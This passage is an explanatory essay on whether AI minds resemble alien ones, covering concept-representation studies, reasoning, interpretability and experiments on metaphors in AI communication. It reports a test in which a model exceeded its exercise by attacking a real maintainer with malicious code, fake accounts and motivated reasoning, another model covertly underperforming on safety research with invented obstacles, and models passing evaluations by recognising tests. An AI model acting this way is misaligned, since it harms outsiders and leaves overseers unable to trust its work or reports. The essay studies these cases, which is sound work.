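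The usual theoretical framework for thinking about strange minds comes from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) urged researchers to explore the whole range of possible designs, from animals to machines, and ask which mental skills each design produces. He argued against looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. A bee can find its way home and a chess program can plan ten moves ahead, but neither can do what the other does, so asking which has more of a mind isn't very useful.

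The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has since popularized Sloman's phrase. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrial and artificial minds in this space, as well as biological ones that could have evolved but never did. Comparing AI to an alien intelligence amounts to claiming that AI minds are far from ours in this space.

*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that infinitely many are possible. Even if human minds are a tiny fraction of these, it doesn't follow that an AI's mind will almost certainly be unlike ours, because developers don't pick a mind at random, any more than they pick a goal at random. So far, they have mostly trained AI to predict what people write.

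Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns the same space, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach an end, which makes the thesis fairly modest. For example, the same satnav can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a house that the driver plans to burgle.

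The orthogonality thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers raise the more serious objection that a fully rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replied that a system could be extremely good at planning without being rational in that richer sense. His reply is sound, but philosophers still disagree about whether planning skill could reach a superhuman level without that kind of rationality.

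Bostrom also thought that people could sometimes predict an AI's goals, for example if its makers had modelled it on a human brain and it had inherited human motives. The possibility of inherited motives has become more relevant since 2012, because language models learn from human writing. Only experiments can settle whether they pick up human motives from it.

### How AI models represent the world

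Psychologists can study how people group objects by showing them three and asking which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, people may group the milk with the wine instead, because both are drinks. With enough answers, researchers can work out which properties people rely on.

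Changde Du and 12 co-authors gave this test to AI models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, 2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision, which also takes pictures. They could compare these with the same number of human choices, which came from 12,340 people according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

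The team then looked for a small set of properties that would reproduce the choices and settled on 66. Most had an obvious meaning, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a strong match between the models' properties and those behind people's choices. The models' properties also matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models that accept images as input matched people's choices better than the others did.

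The match wasn't complete, and other work suggests where the gaps are. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the concepts inside language models to predict people's odd-one-out choices. People agree with one another only about 68% of the time on this test, where guessing would give 33%, and the models' predictions fell short of 68%. The models differed from people mainly on visual properties. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found a similar pattern in older models, using 4,442 words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated words much as people do for qualities such as emotion, but matched people less closely on the senses and movement. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5, apparently because it had also learned from images.

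This is good evidence against the idea that an AI must divide the world up in ways we wouldn't recognize. But the test used objects that people had named and photographed, and the models had learned from what people wrote about those objects. An odd-one-out test with household objects would never reveal concepts we have no words for, perhaps about protein shapes or patterns in network traffic. A model could have thousands of these concepts and still sort tomatoes and tables as we do.

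A more ambitious hypothesis would explain the likeness without relying on human data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models become more alike as they improve because they are all modelling the same world. They took pictures with captions and checked which items each model treated as most similar. Better language models agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. If the hypothesis is right, an AI that had never read human writing, or an actual alien, might still share many of our concepts.

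The agreement Huh and colleagues measured was low in absolute terms. Their best score between a language model and a vision model was about 0.16 out of 1, which means that, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models.

Later tests partly support the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues built a translator that converts one text model's internal codes into another's, without using any examples of the same text coded by both. That could hardly work unless the two models arranged meanings in a similar pattern. But both models were trained on human writing, so the result doesn't show what a system with other training would do. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that the usual measures of similarity tend to rise with the size of the networks, whether or not the networks have become more alike. After they corrected for this, most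 of the large-scale similarity disappeared, but models still matched on which items were close neighbours. For example, two models might both place violins next to cellos but differ in how they place musical instruments relative to furniture.

### How they reason

Similarity in reasoning is harder to measure, because a system can reach the same answer as a person by a different route. The largest attempt so far is Centaur, an AI model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues describe it in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They started from an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and trained it further on records of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose records weren't in the training data better than nearly all the specialized models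 psychologists had built for particular experiments.

One of these experiments shows both how human Centaur can look and how limited its predictions are. A participant makes a first choice, which usually leads to a particular one of two places, and then a second choice there, which may earn a reward. The chances of a reward keep changing. Some people plan, working out which first choice usually leads to the place with the better current chance of a reward, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur showed the same split between planners and repeaters when it played by itself. Its average error in predicting real participants' choices was 0.51, where error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. That corresponds to a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a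 coin toss.

Critics deny that Centaur models the human mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that it predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a mind had produced them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test. People manage about seven, so it presumably doesn't work as we do.

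The critics are probably right about this. Centaur is better evidence that people are predictable than that an AI thinks like a person. It also shows that an AI can predict what we'll do without resembling us, which should worry anyone who hopes that a strange mind would find us hard to predict.

Researchers can sometimes directly trace how a model reaches an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), an Anthropic team traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the answer, while another calculated that its last digit was 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Combined, they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one, then adding the tens.

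The model had learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, and it had learned the explanation from people. People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they praised the knit or the weave, and hardly anyone thought the position had mattered. Such false accounts are therefore not a sign of an alien mind, but they are a good reason not to treat an AI's description of its reasoning as a record of what happened inside it.

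Mistakes are better evidence of a difference between minds than correct answers are. Two pupils who get a sum right may have used different methods, but two who give the same odd wrong answer probably made the same slip. The leading models get easy questions wrong in Google's Humanity's First Exam, and the Go programs lost to a ring of stones. A comparably skilled person would rarely fail in these ways. Even these mistakes need careful interpretation, because people have peculiar failures too, which a machine might not share. For example, people see one of two equal lines as longer when the lines have arrowheads at their ends, even after measuring them.

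### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

People can sometimes learn to understand an unfamiliar way of thinking. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players didn't already have and teach them to grandmasters.

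The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from weaker lines it had considered. Each pattern was a candidate concept. To test whether a candidate could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions. They also dropped candidates that human games could explain about as well as AlphaZero's own games.

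Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Afterward, they saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, without any explanation in words. All four did better on new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The study was small and had no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Its method also kept only concepts that could be taught, at least to a machine, and discarded most of the candidates, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge a person could learn. But it does refute the idea that everything a superhuman system knows must be beyond us, and AlphaZero's training was about as unlike a human upbringing as that of any successful program.

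Chess is also an unusually favourable case for learning from an AI. The board is small, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a grandmaster can check a surprising move by playing it out. If a superintelligence recommended an unfamiliar economic policy, people might have to wait 20 years to find out whether they had understood it.

### What they want

Saying that an AI wants something means that it keeps steering towards it, whether or not it feels anything. The most detailed evidence on this comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

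In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. When its first attempts failed, it turned to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organizations.

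During the attack, the model's written reasoning referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI's researchers investigated whether this was an honest mistake (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). An AI on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the model's summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

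After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also one-sided. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to finish the task.

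This is a very human failing. Someone who wants to keep a wallet he has found may decide that its owner is probably rich. Mythos 5 seems to have given far more weight to completing its task than to a limit it could describe correctly. Nothing in the study suggests that it had an exotic goal or any ill will toward the maintainer.

That is evidence against the hope that an AI will behave well once it understands human values. Mythos 5 understood them well enough to give the right answer when asked. An alien that had studied us for a century might do the same, and it would still be a mistake to rely on its good behaviour. However, the gap between a model's answers and its behaviour should be interpreted with caution, because its size depends partly on the question. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the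 researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks are. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it refrained.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
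|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 did not attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties, so a more capable model with the same wants might well have attacked. The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is more encouraging. Two versions of one company's model rarely differ that much in what they know, so if the drop is real, an AI's wants depend heavily on the details of its training. The word "species" is misleading because it suggests that all AIs share a nature.

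The drop may not be entirely real. Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether later models have better goals or are better at noticing when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly said that its tool results were fake.

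### Assistants as characters

One explanation for these human-sounding faults is that an AI assistant is a character. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah argue that a language model first learns to imitate all kinds of people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they will write or say next. Further training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. The assistant is therefore something like a person in a story, with traits that come from human writing.

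This account explains why a model that Anthropic trained to cheat on programming tasks also started to sabotage safety research and express a wish for power. Cheating at programming has little to do with seeking power, but a character who cheats is more likely to be bad in other ways too. When the developers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, the wider bad behaviour didn't appear, presumably because a character who cheats on request is only following instructions.

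If the account is right, calling today's assistants alien is misleading, and we can predict a good deal about them by asking what sort of person would act as they do. But Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the system the character explains. The network that produces the character might have no aims of its own. Or it might have aims that differ from the character's, as an actor's aims differ from those of the part. The alien comparison could then still fit the network, even though it doesn't fit the assistant.

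Some recent AI behaviour fits several explanations equally well. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI's researchers noticed the model adding needless steps and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. On matched programming tasks, it met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the researchers presented the work as safety research and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work. The model might be sabotaging the research because it doesn't want people to control AI. But the gap grew by half when the researchers instructed it to be careful, and Marcus Williams suggests that it found the tasks dubious and didn't want to refuse openly. An employee might work slowly for the same reason if she thought her assignment was shady.

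### How far people can read an AI's internals

Developers can record every signal inside an AI, which nobody could do with an alien visitor's brain. The hard part is understanding the billions of numbers they record. If they could read an AI's goals directly, the strangeness of its mind would matter much less.

The leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside a network, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact, but this has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

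Partial methods work better. One of them, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts a model uses partway through its calculations. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first have to identify Texas, and the lens can detect this step even if the model never writes it down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that finds these steps more reliably. Another method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used this method and found that the model sometimes internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning it.

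Tools for examining a model's internals can correct a false impression of an AI's goals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found the internal signal for this awareness and weakened it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this only because they had access to the model's internals, a large advantage over anyone who has to judge an alien by its behaviour alone.

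Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The reasoning that models write out as they work is the easiest source of evidence, but it is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 relied heavily on written reasoning, so investigators might learn less from a similar study of a later model.

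Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the parts of a network were never as tangled as most researchers believed. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, the units that make up the network. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each of the two directions in which they can respond. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He found that a neuron's function often grows in ways that make sense to someone who has watched it happen. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself".

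If Cammarata is right, networks are built from concepts that people can mostly recognize, which suggests that they don't represent the world in an alien way. He admits that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Even if they hold up, someone could know what each neuron does and still miss something dangerous in how the neurons work together.

### From today's models to a superintelligence

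A single result on a present-day model can refute a general claim about AI, and it wouldn't need repeating on a superintelligence. AlphaZero's concepts disprove the claim that people can't learn anything new from a superhuman system, and Mythos 5 disproves the claim that an AI that recognizes harm will avoid causing it. But findings about how often something happens, or how closely AI concepts match ours, apply only to systems that resemble the ones researchers tested.

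A superintelligence may not resemble people, because the likeness between AI and people depends at least partly on human data, and developers may come to rely less on that data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that when good human data runs short, AI could learn from data it generates by acting in simulations and in the real world. Game programs have already made this change. The first AlphaGo started by studying human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and became much stronger. The same change in a general system might remove much of what makes today's assistants seem like people.

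Genewein and colleagues also think that a superintelligence might come from a new type of AI, from AI improving itself, or from very large groups of AI agents working together. A new type of AI might have neither the strange errors nor the familiar traits of today's models, so evidence of difference and evidence of likeness might both fail to apply to it. The experiments described here also tested only one model at a time, and they might miss what a large group would do, just as interviewing a bank's clerks one by one might not reveal things the bank does that none of them intends.

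Trends would therefore be more useful than single results. Researchers could repeat the odd-one-out test on every new generation of models and add questions about things people have no names for. They could also keep comparing what models say about harmful acts with what they do when a task gives them an incentive to commit one. If models' actions came to match their words more closely while the models became less able to recognize a test, that would be real evidence that their wants were improving. Currently, the models with the best results are also among those that most often suspect they are being tested.

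## Choosing among comparisons and testing them on an audience

Today's AI assistants learned their manner from human writing, so "alien" describes them poorly, and nobody knows how well it will describe a superintelligence. Other comparisons involve gorillas, ants, a tiger cub and the printing press. The choice depends on what the speaker wants listeners to learn, because no comparison teaches everything well. The lesson may be how large the gap in ability could be, that an AI might have options we can't imagine, that we don't know what it would want, or that people are responsible for what they build.

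### Gorillas and ants

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell describes the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, the human line became much cleverer, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of their own future alongside much more intelligent machines.

Gorillas have one big advantage over aliens as a comparison, because they are real and anyone can check what happened to them. Loggers, farmers and miners harmed gorillas with very little hatred, because they wanted the forest for other things. Listeners learn that a more capable species can do terrible harm without meaning to, a point they would miss if they were picturing an alien invasion. Mountain gorillas have also recovered to just over 1,000 because some people decided to protect them, which shows how much depends on what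 the more capable side wants.

Unlike people developing AI, gorillas didn't design humans, test them or discuss whether to make them. Listeners who hear the gorilla comparison might conclude that our fate is settled as soon as something smarter exists, and forget that people are still deciding whether to build it. The comparison also overstates the importance of individual intelligence. A lone human without tools would lose a fight with a gorilla, and our species became powerful partly by working in groups and passing on what it learned.

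A comparison with ants is better for explaining options that no human could think of. A speaker can't give an example of such an option, because she is human. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* gets around this by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study medicine, so they can do nothing when a disease destroys the colonies. In the second, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognize. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal.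 In the last memoir, a council of humans is debating what the ants would want if they understood physics, and engineers are building spaceships to carry some of the ants at nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer assumes throughout that the technical side of alignment works. The humans do what the ants asked for, in one sense or another, but the results are disappointing or bizarre. This comparison shows more clearly than any other that obedience might not be enough.

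The comparison with ants assumes a huge gap between AI and humans. An AI only slightly better than the best expert in every field would meet most definitions of superintelligence, and people could probably follow much of its reasoning, as grandmasters followed some of AlphaZero's ideas, whereas an ant will never understand farming. Conitzer doubts that humans could learn to understand everything important, partly because we still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. That example supports both sides, because engineers without this grasp still use quantum physics to design chips. Conitzer also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one that is far ahead of us in only a few abilities. Anyone who uses the ant comparison should make clear which kind of AI they mean.

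### Tiger cubs, mothers and a country of geniuses

Hinton has used other comparisons besides aliens. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports that Hinton compared us to the owner of a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless she can be very sure it won't want to kill her when it grows up. Hinton called this the best way to understand the danger "emotionally".

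The tiger cub conveys responsibility well, because the owner chose to keep it and can still give it up. It also puts the burden of proof on the owner. But everyone knows what adult tigers are like, so listeners already assume the cub will become dangerous, as they do with the baby chimpanzee that Barnett objected to. Tigers are also dangerous because of their teeth and claws, and zoos can keep them behind fences because people are cleverer than tigers. A listener could reasonably conclude that a superintelligence needs only a strong enough cage, which is close to the opposite of what Hinton believes.

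Hinton also has a more hopeful comparison. According to Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton*, he says a baby controlling its mother is our only model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He wants researchers to give AI something like a mother's care for her child. Unlike most of the comparisons, this one suggests what a good outcome might look like.

A rabies virus can make a dog bite, so a baby and its mother are not the only case of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The rabies case is not a reassuring model, though. "Control" is also too strong a word for what a baby does. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets. Babies also grow up, whereas humans might stay dependent on a superintelligence for good. Mothers care for their babies largely because evolution favoured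 those who did, so developers would still have the hard problem of producing that care by training.

Cybernetic Forests objects instead to the premise that machines will want to take control. At a Toronto conference where Hinton spoke, people debated whether maternal AI was the right strategy, and many seemed to accept on his word that such machines were coming. The complaint is fair, because a vivid comparison can lead people to skip a step in the argument. The essay also holds that language models only put words in statistically likely places, which is harder to reconcile with systems that prove famous conjectures.

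Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes what he calls "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) presents this as a picture of superintelligence, in which countless highly intelligent models use computers and the internet, finish weeks-long tasks without supervision and work together. The phrase fits the group-based definitions of superintelligence, and listeners have some idea of what many clever people can do together. The word "datacenter" also reminds them that someone owns the system and pays for its electricity.

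The phrase doesn't specify what the geniuses want. Amodei introduced it in a mostly optimistic essay, while MIRI used almost the same picture, a small nation of very fast scientists, to argue that humans would lose a conflict. It therefore suits an explanation of the idea, but anyone using it as a warning would have to add a reason for concern. "Geniuses" also suggests people, with loyalties and a need for sleep, which makes it hard to imagine a system that can settle a mathematical conjecture but still miscount mugs.

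### AI as a cultural or an ordinary technology

Some researchers think comparing AI to any creature is a mistake. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, more like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies than like intelligent agents. In their view, a language model helps people use what other people have written, somewhat as a market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know.

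Comparing AI to a printing press leads people to ask who owns it, who checks what comes out and who loses work because of it. Societies have had centuries to develop answers for print, including editors, libel laws and public libraries. This is probably the best comparison for an audience that wants to know what institutions should do about the AI they already have.

The comparison with the printing press fits AI agents less well. Claude Mythos 5 opened fake accounts to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, which a printing press cannot do. Farrell and his co-authors were also describing existing models, so a reader could agree with everything they wrote and still worry about later systems.

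Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with ordinary technologies such as electricity has a similar limit. They use it to argue that institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, and electricity is a good example because factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. But they doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, so a speaker who explains it by comparing it to electricity is implicitly arguing that the audience needn't think about it much. That's a legitimate position, but she should argue for it openly.

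| Comparison | Best used to convey | What listeners may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Alien civilisation | Uncertain motives | Nobody on Earth can affect what arrives |
| Gorillas and humans | What a gap in ability can lead to | The outcome is settled once the gap exists |
| Ants and humans | Unfamiliar options | People could never follow an AI's reasoning |
| Tiger cub | The makers' responsibility | A strong enough cage would do |
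| Mother and baby | A goal for alignment | Care for us would come naturally |
| Country of geniuses | The size of the gap in ability | The AI would have human wants and no odd weaknesses |
| Print or markets | The responsibility of owners and institutions | AI can't take actions of its own |
| Electricity | How slowly society may change | Outperforming people at everything wouldn't matter much |

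Of these comparisons, the alien one best conveys that we don't know what a superintelligence would want, as long as the speaker doesn't describe the aliens as invaders. It is among the worst for conveying that people are responsible for the superintelligence they build, unless the speaker adds that companies are building the aliens.

### Comparisons in law and policy

A comparison can also suggest to a legislator what kind of law to write. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons for AI and what each emphasizes to policymakers. If officials see AI as a product, they will think of product-safety rules, which may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. If they see it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons, they will think of races between states. According to the review, the alien comparison emphasizes inhumanity,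 incomprehensibility and deception.

None of those features implies a particular law. A legislator who believes that AI is incomprehensible may see little use in requiring tests or explanations, and may think the only choices are to ban it or hope for the best. Maas warns that calling AI a "black box" can make the technology seem impossible to change and draw attention away from the human decisions behind it. The same warning applies to "alien", probably more strongly.

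Maas describes how comparisons have affected other technologies at every stage from the laboratory to the courtroom. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested in it during a downturn in the early 2000s. People who call data "the new oil" tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while those who compare it to sunlight want everyone to share it. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. The other side compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would make training look more like study than copying.

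These cases show that lawyers and officials fight over metaphors, so they evidently think metaphors matter. The cases are weaker evidence that a metaphor changed any decision. For example, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and set up a Cyber Command. But it had good reasons to organize its hackers regardless of the metaphor.

The Institute for Law & AI suggests asking which features of AI a comparison emphasizes, which it leaves out, and which other comparisons could have conveyed the same features. If people who hear about approaching aliens come to believe that nobody can stop a company from building superintelligence, they have learned something false from the comparison, and an experiment can measure how often that happens. Maas's view that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, therefore seems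 too generous.

### The beast and virus experiments

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When the students proposed solutions, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reforms, such as better schools.

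A second experiment changed only one word of the report, and the results were 71% with "beast" and 54% with "virus". In a third, people thought of a synonym for one of the two words and then read a report that contained neither, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that the metaphor has to be applied to crime to have an effect. Only 3% of the students in the first experiment picked out the metaphor as an important influence on them, and most credited the statistics.

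In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the test that had produced the 18-point gap, and the metaphor made no detectable difference in any of their four experiments. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and asked people to rank five policies. They ran the test once in Dutch and three times in English, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. In the largest experiment, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 among people who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral one.

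Steen and colleagues did find that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. If the researchers had tested only the beast version, before and after reading, they would have attributed the whole increase to the metaphor.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied a year later in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed its meaning. Earlier raters had considered it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but raters in 2014 considered it closer to reform. When the researchers moved it to the reform category, a gap of about five points appeared in the largest of the four experiments. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after the results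 were in, which always leaves some doubt.

They also ran a new experiment without the ambiguous policy. Of 521 people, 61.0% of those who read about a beast preferred police patrols to school reform, compared with 53.4% of those who read about a virus. They reported this as statistically significant because people's choices matched the metaphor they had read slightly more than half the time. A direct comparison of the two groups is less convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 16 points, so the true difference could be zero.

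Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and called the result a successful replication. But the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction, and only after they left out the 26% of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference wasn't significant.

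The effect is probably real but much smaller than the first experiment suggested. Meta-analyses of metaphor and persuasion also show small average effects, which vary a lot between studies. A speaker should neither expect nor worry much that the word "alien" will transform an audience's opinions.

### What tests of AI messages and alien news have found

No published experiment appears to have tested the alien comparison by giving some people an explanation of superintelligence that includes it and others the same explanation without it. Several studies are similar enough to be useful.

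The newest study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of human-like wording. American participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and another said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. After exclusions, 718 people read one of these versions. The combined results for both technologies showed evidence of little or no effect from the human-like wording on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. The result on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

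Another 97 people read three alarming articles, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data fitted a change in that opinion about 147,000 times better than no change. They were also less confident that safety tests work. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style.

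They are probably right, but the test of the alarming articles had no control group. Everyone who read them had just spent about half an hour on a survey about AI's harms, and the crime experiments showed that exposure to a topic can change opinions by itself. The questions about safety tests also differed before and after, which may explain some of the change in the answers. More surprisingly, the results on loss of control were inconclusive, even though that is the fear such articles most obviously appeal to. With only 97 readers, the test could easily have missed a modest change.

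A much larger project by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) did have comparison groups. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common objection that warnings about superintelligence distract the public from present problems. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a headline, so they can't show whether newspapers or legislators get distracted.

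Researchers have also done some work on the other half of the comparison, how people feel about aliens. Kwon and colleagues (2018) asked roughly 500 Americans to describe how they would react to the discovery of microbial life beyond Earth. They used more positive words than negative ones, and so did people who read a real news article about possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite. Press coverage of earlier possible discoveries was also more positive than negative. These findings are about microbes, so they don't contradict Russell's guess that news of a superior civilisation would cause pandemonium. But they suggest that "alien life" makes some people curious when a speaker expects them to be afraid.

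Listeners may also already have their own comparison. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the public's metaphors for AI, because metaphors can reveal attitudes that people find hard to state directly. Before starting, a speaker can ask a small audience to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and adapt her explanation to the answers, since people who wrote "a calculator" need a different explanation from people who wrote "a thief".

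### How to test the alien comparison

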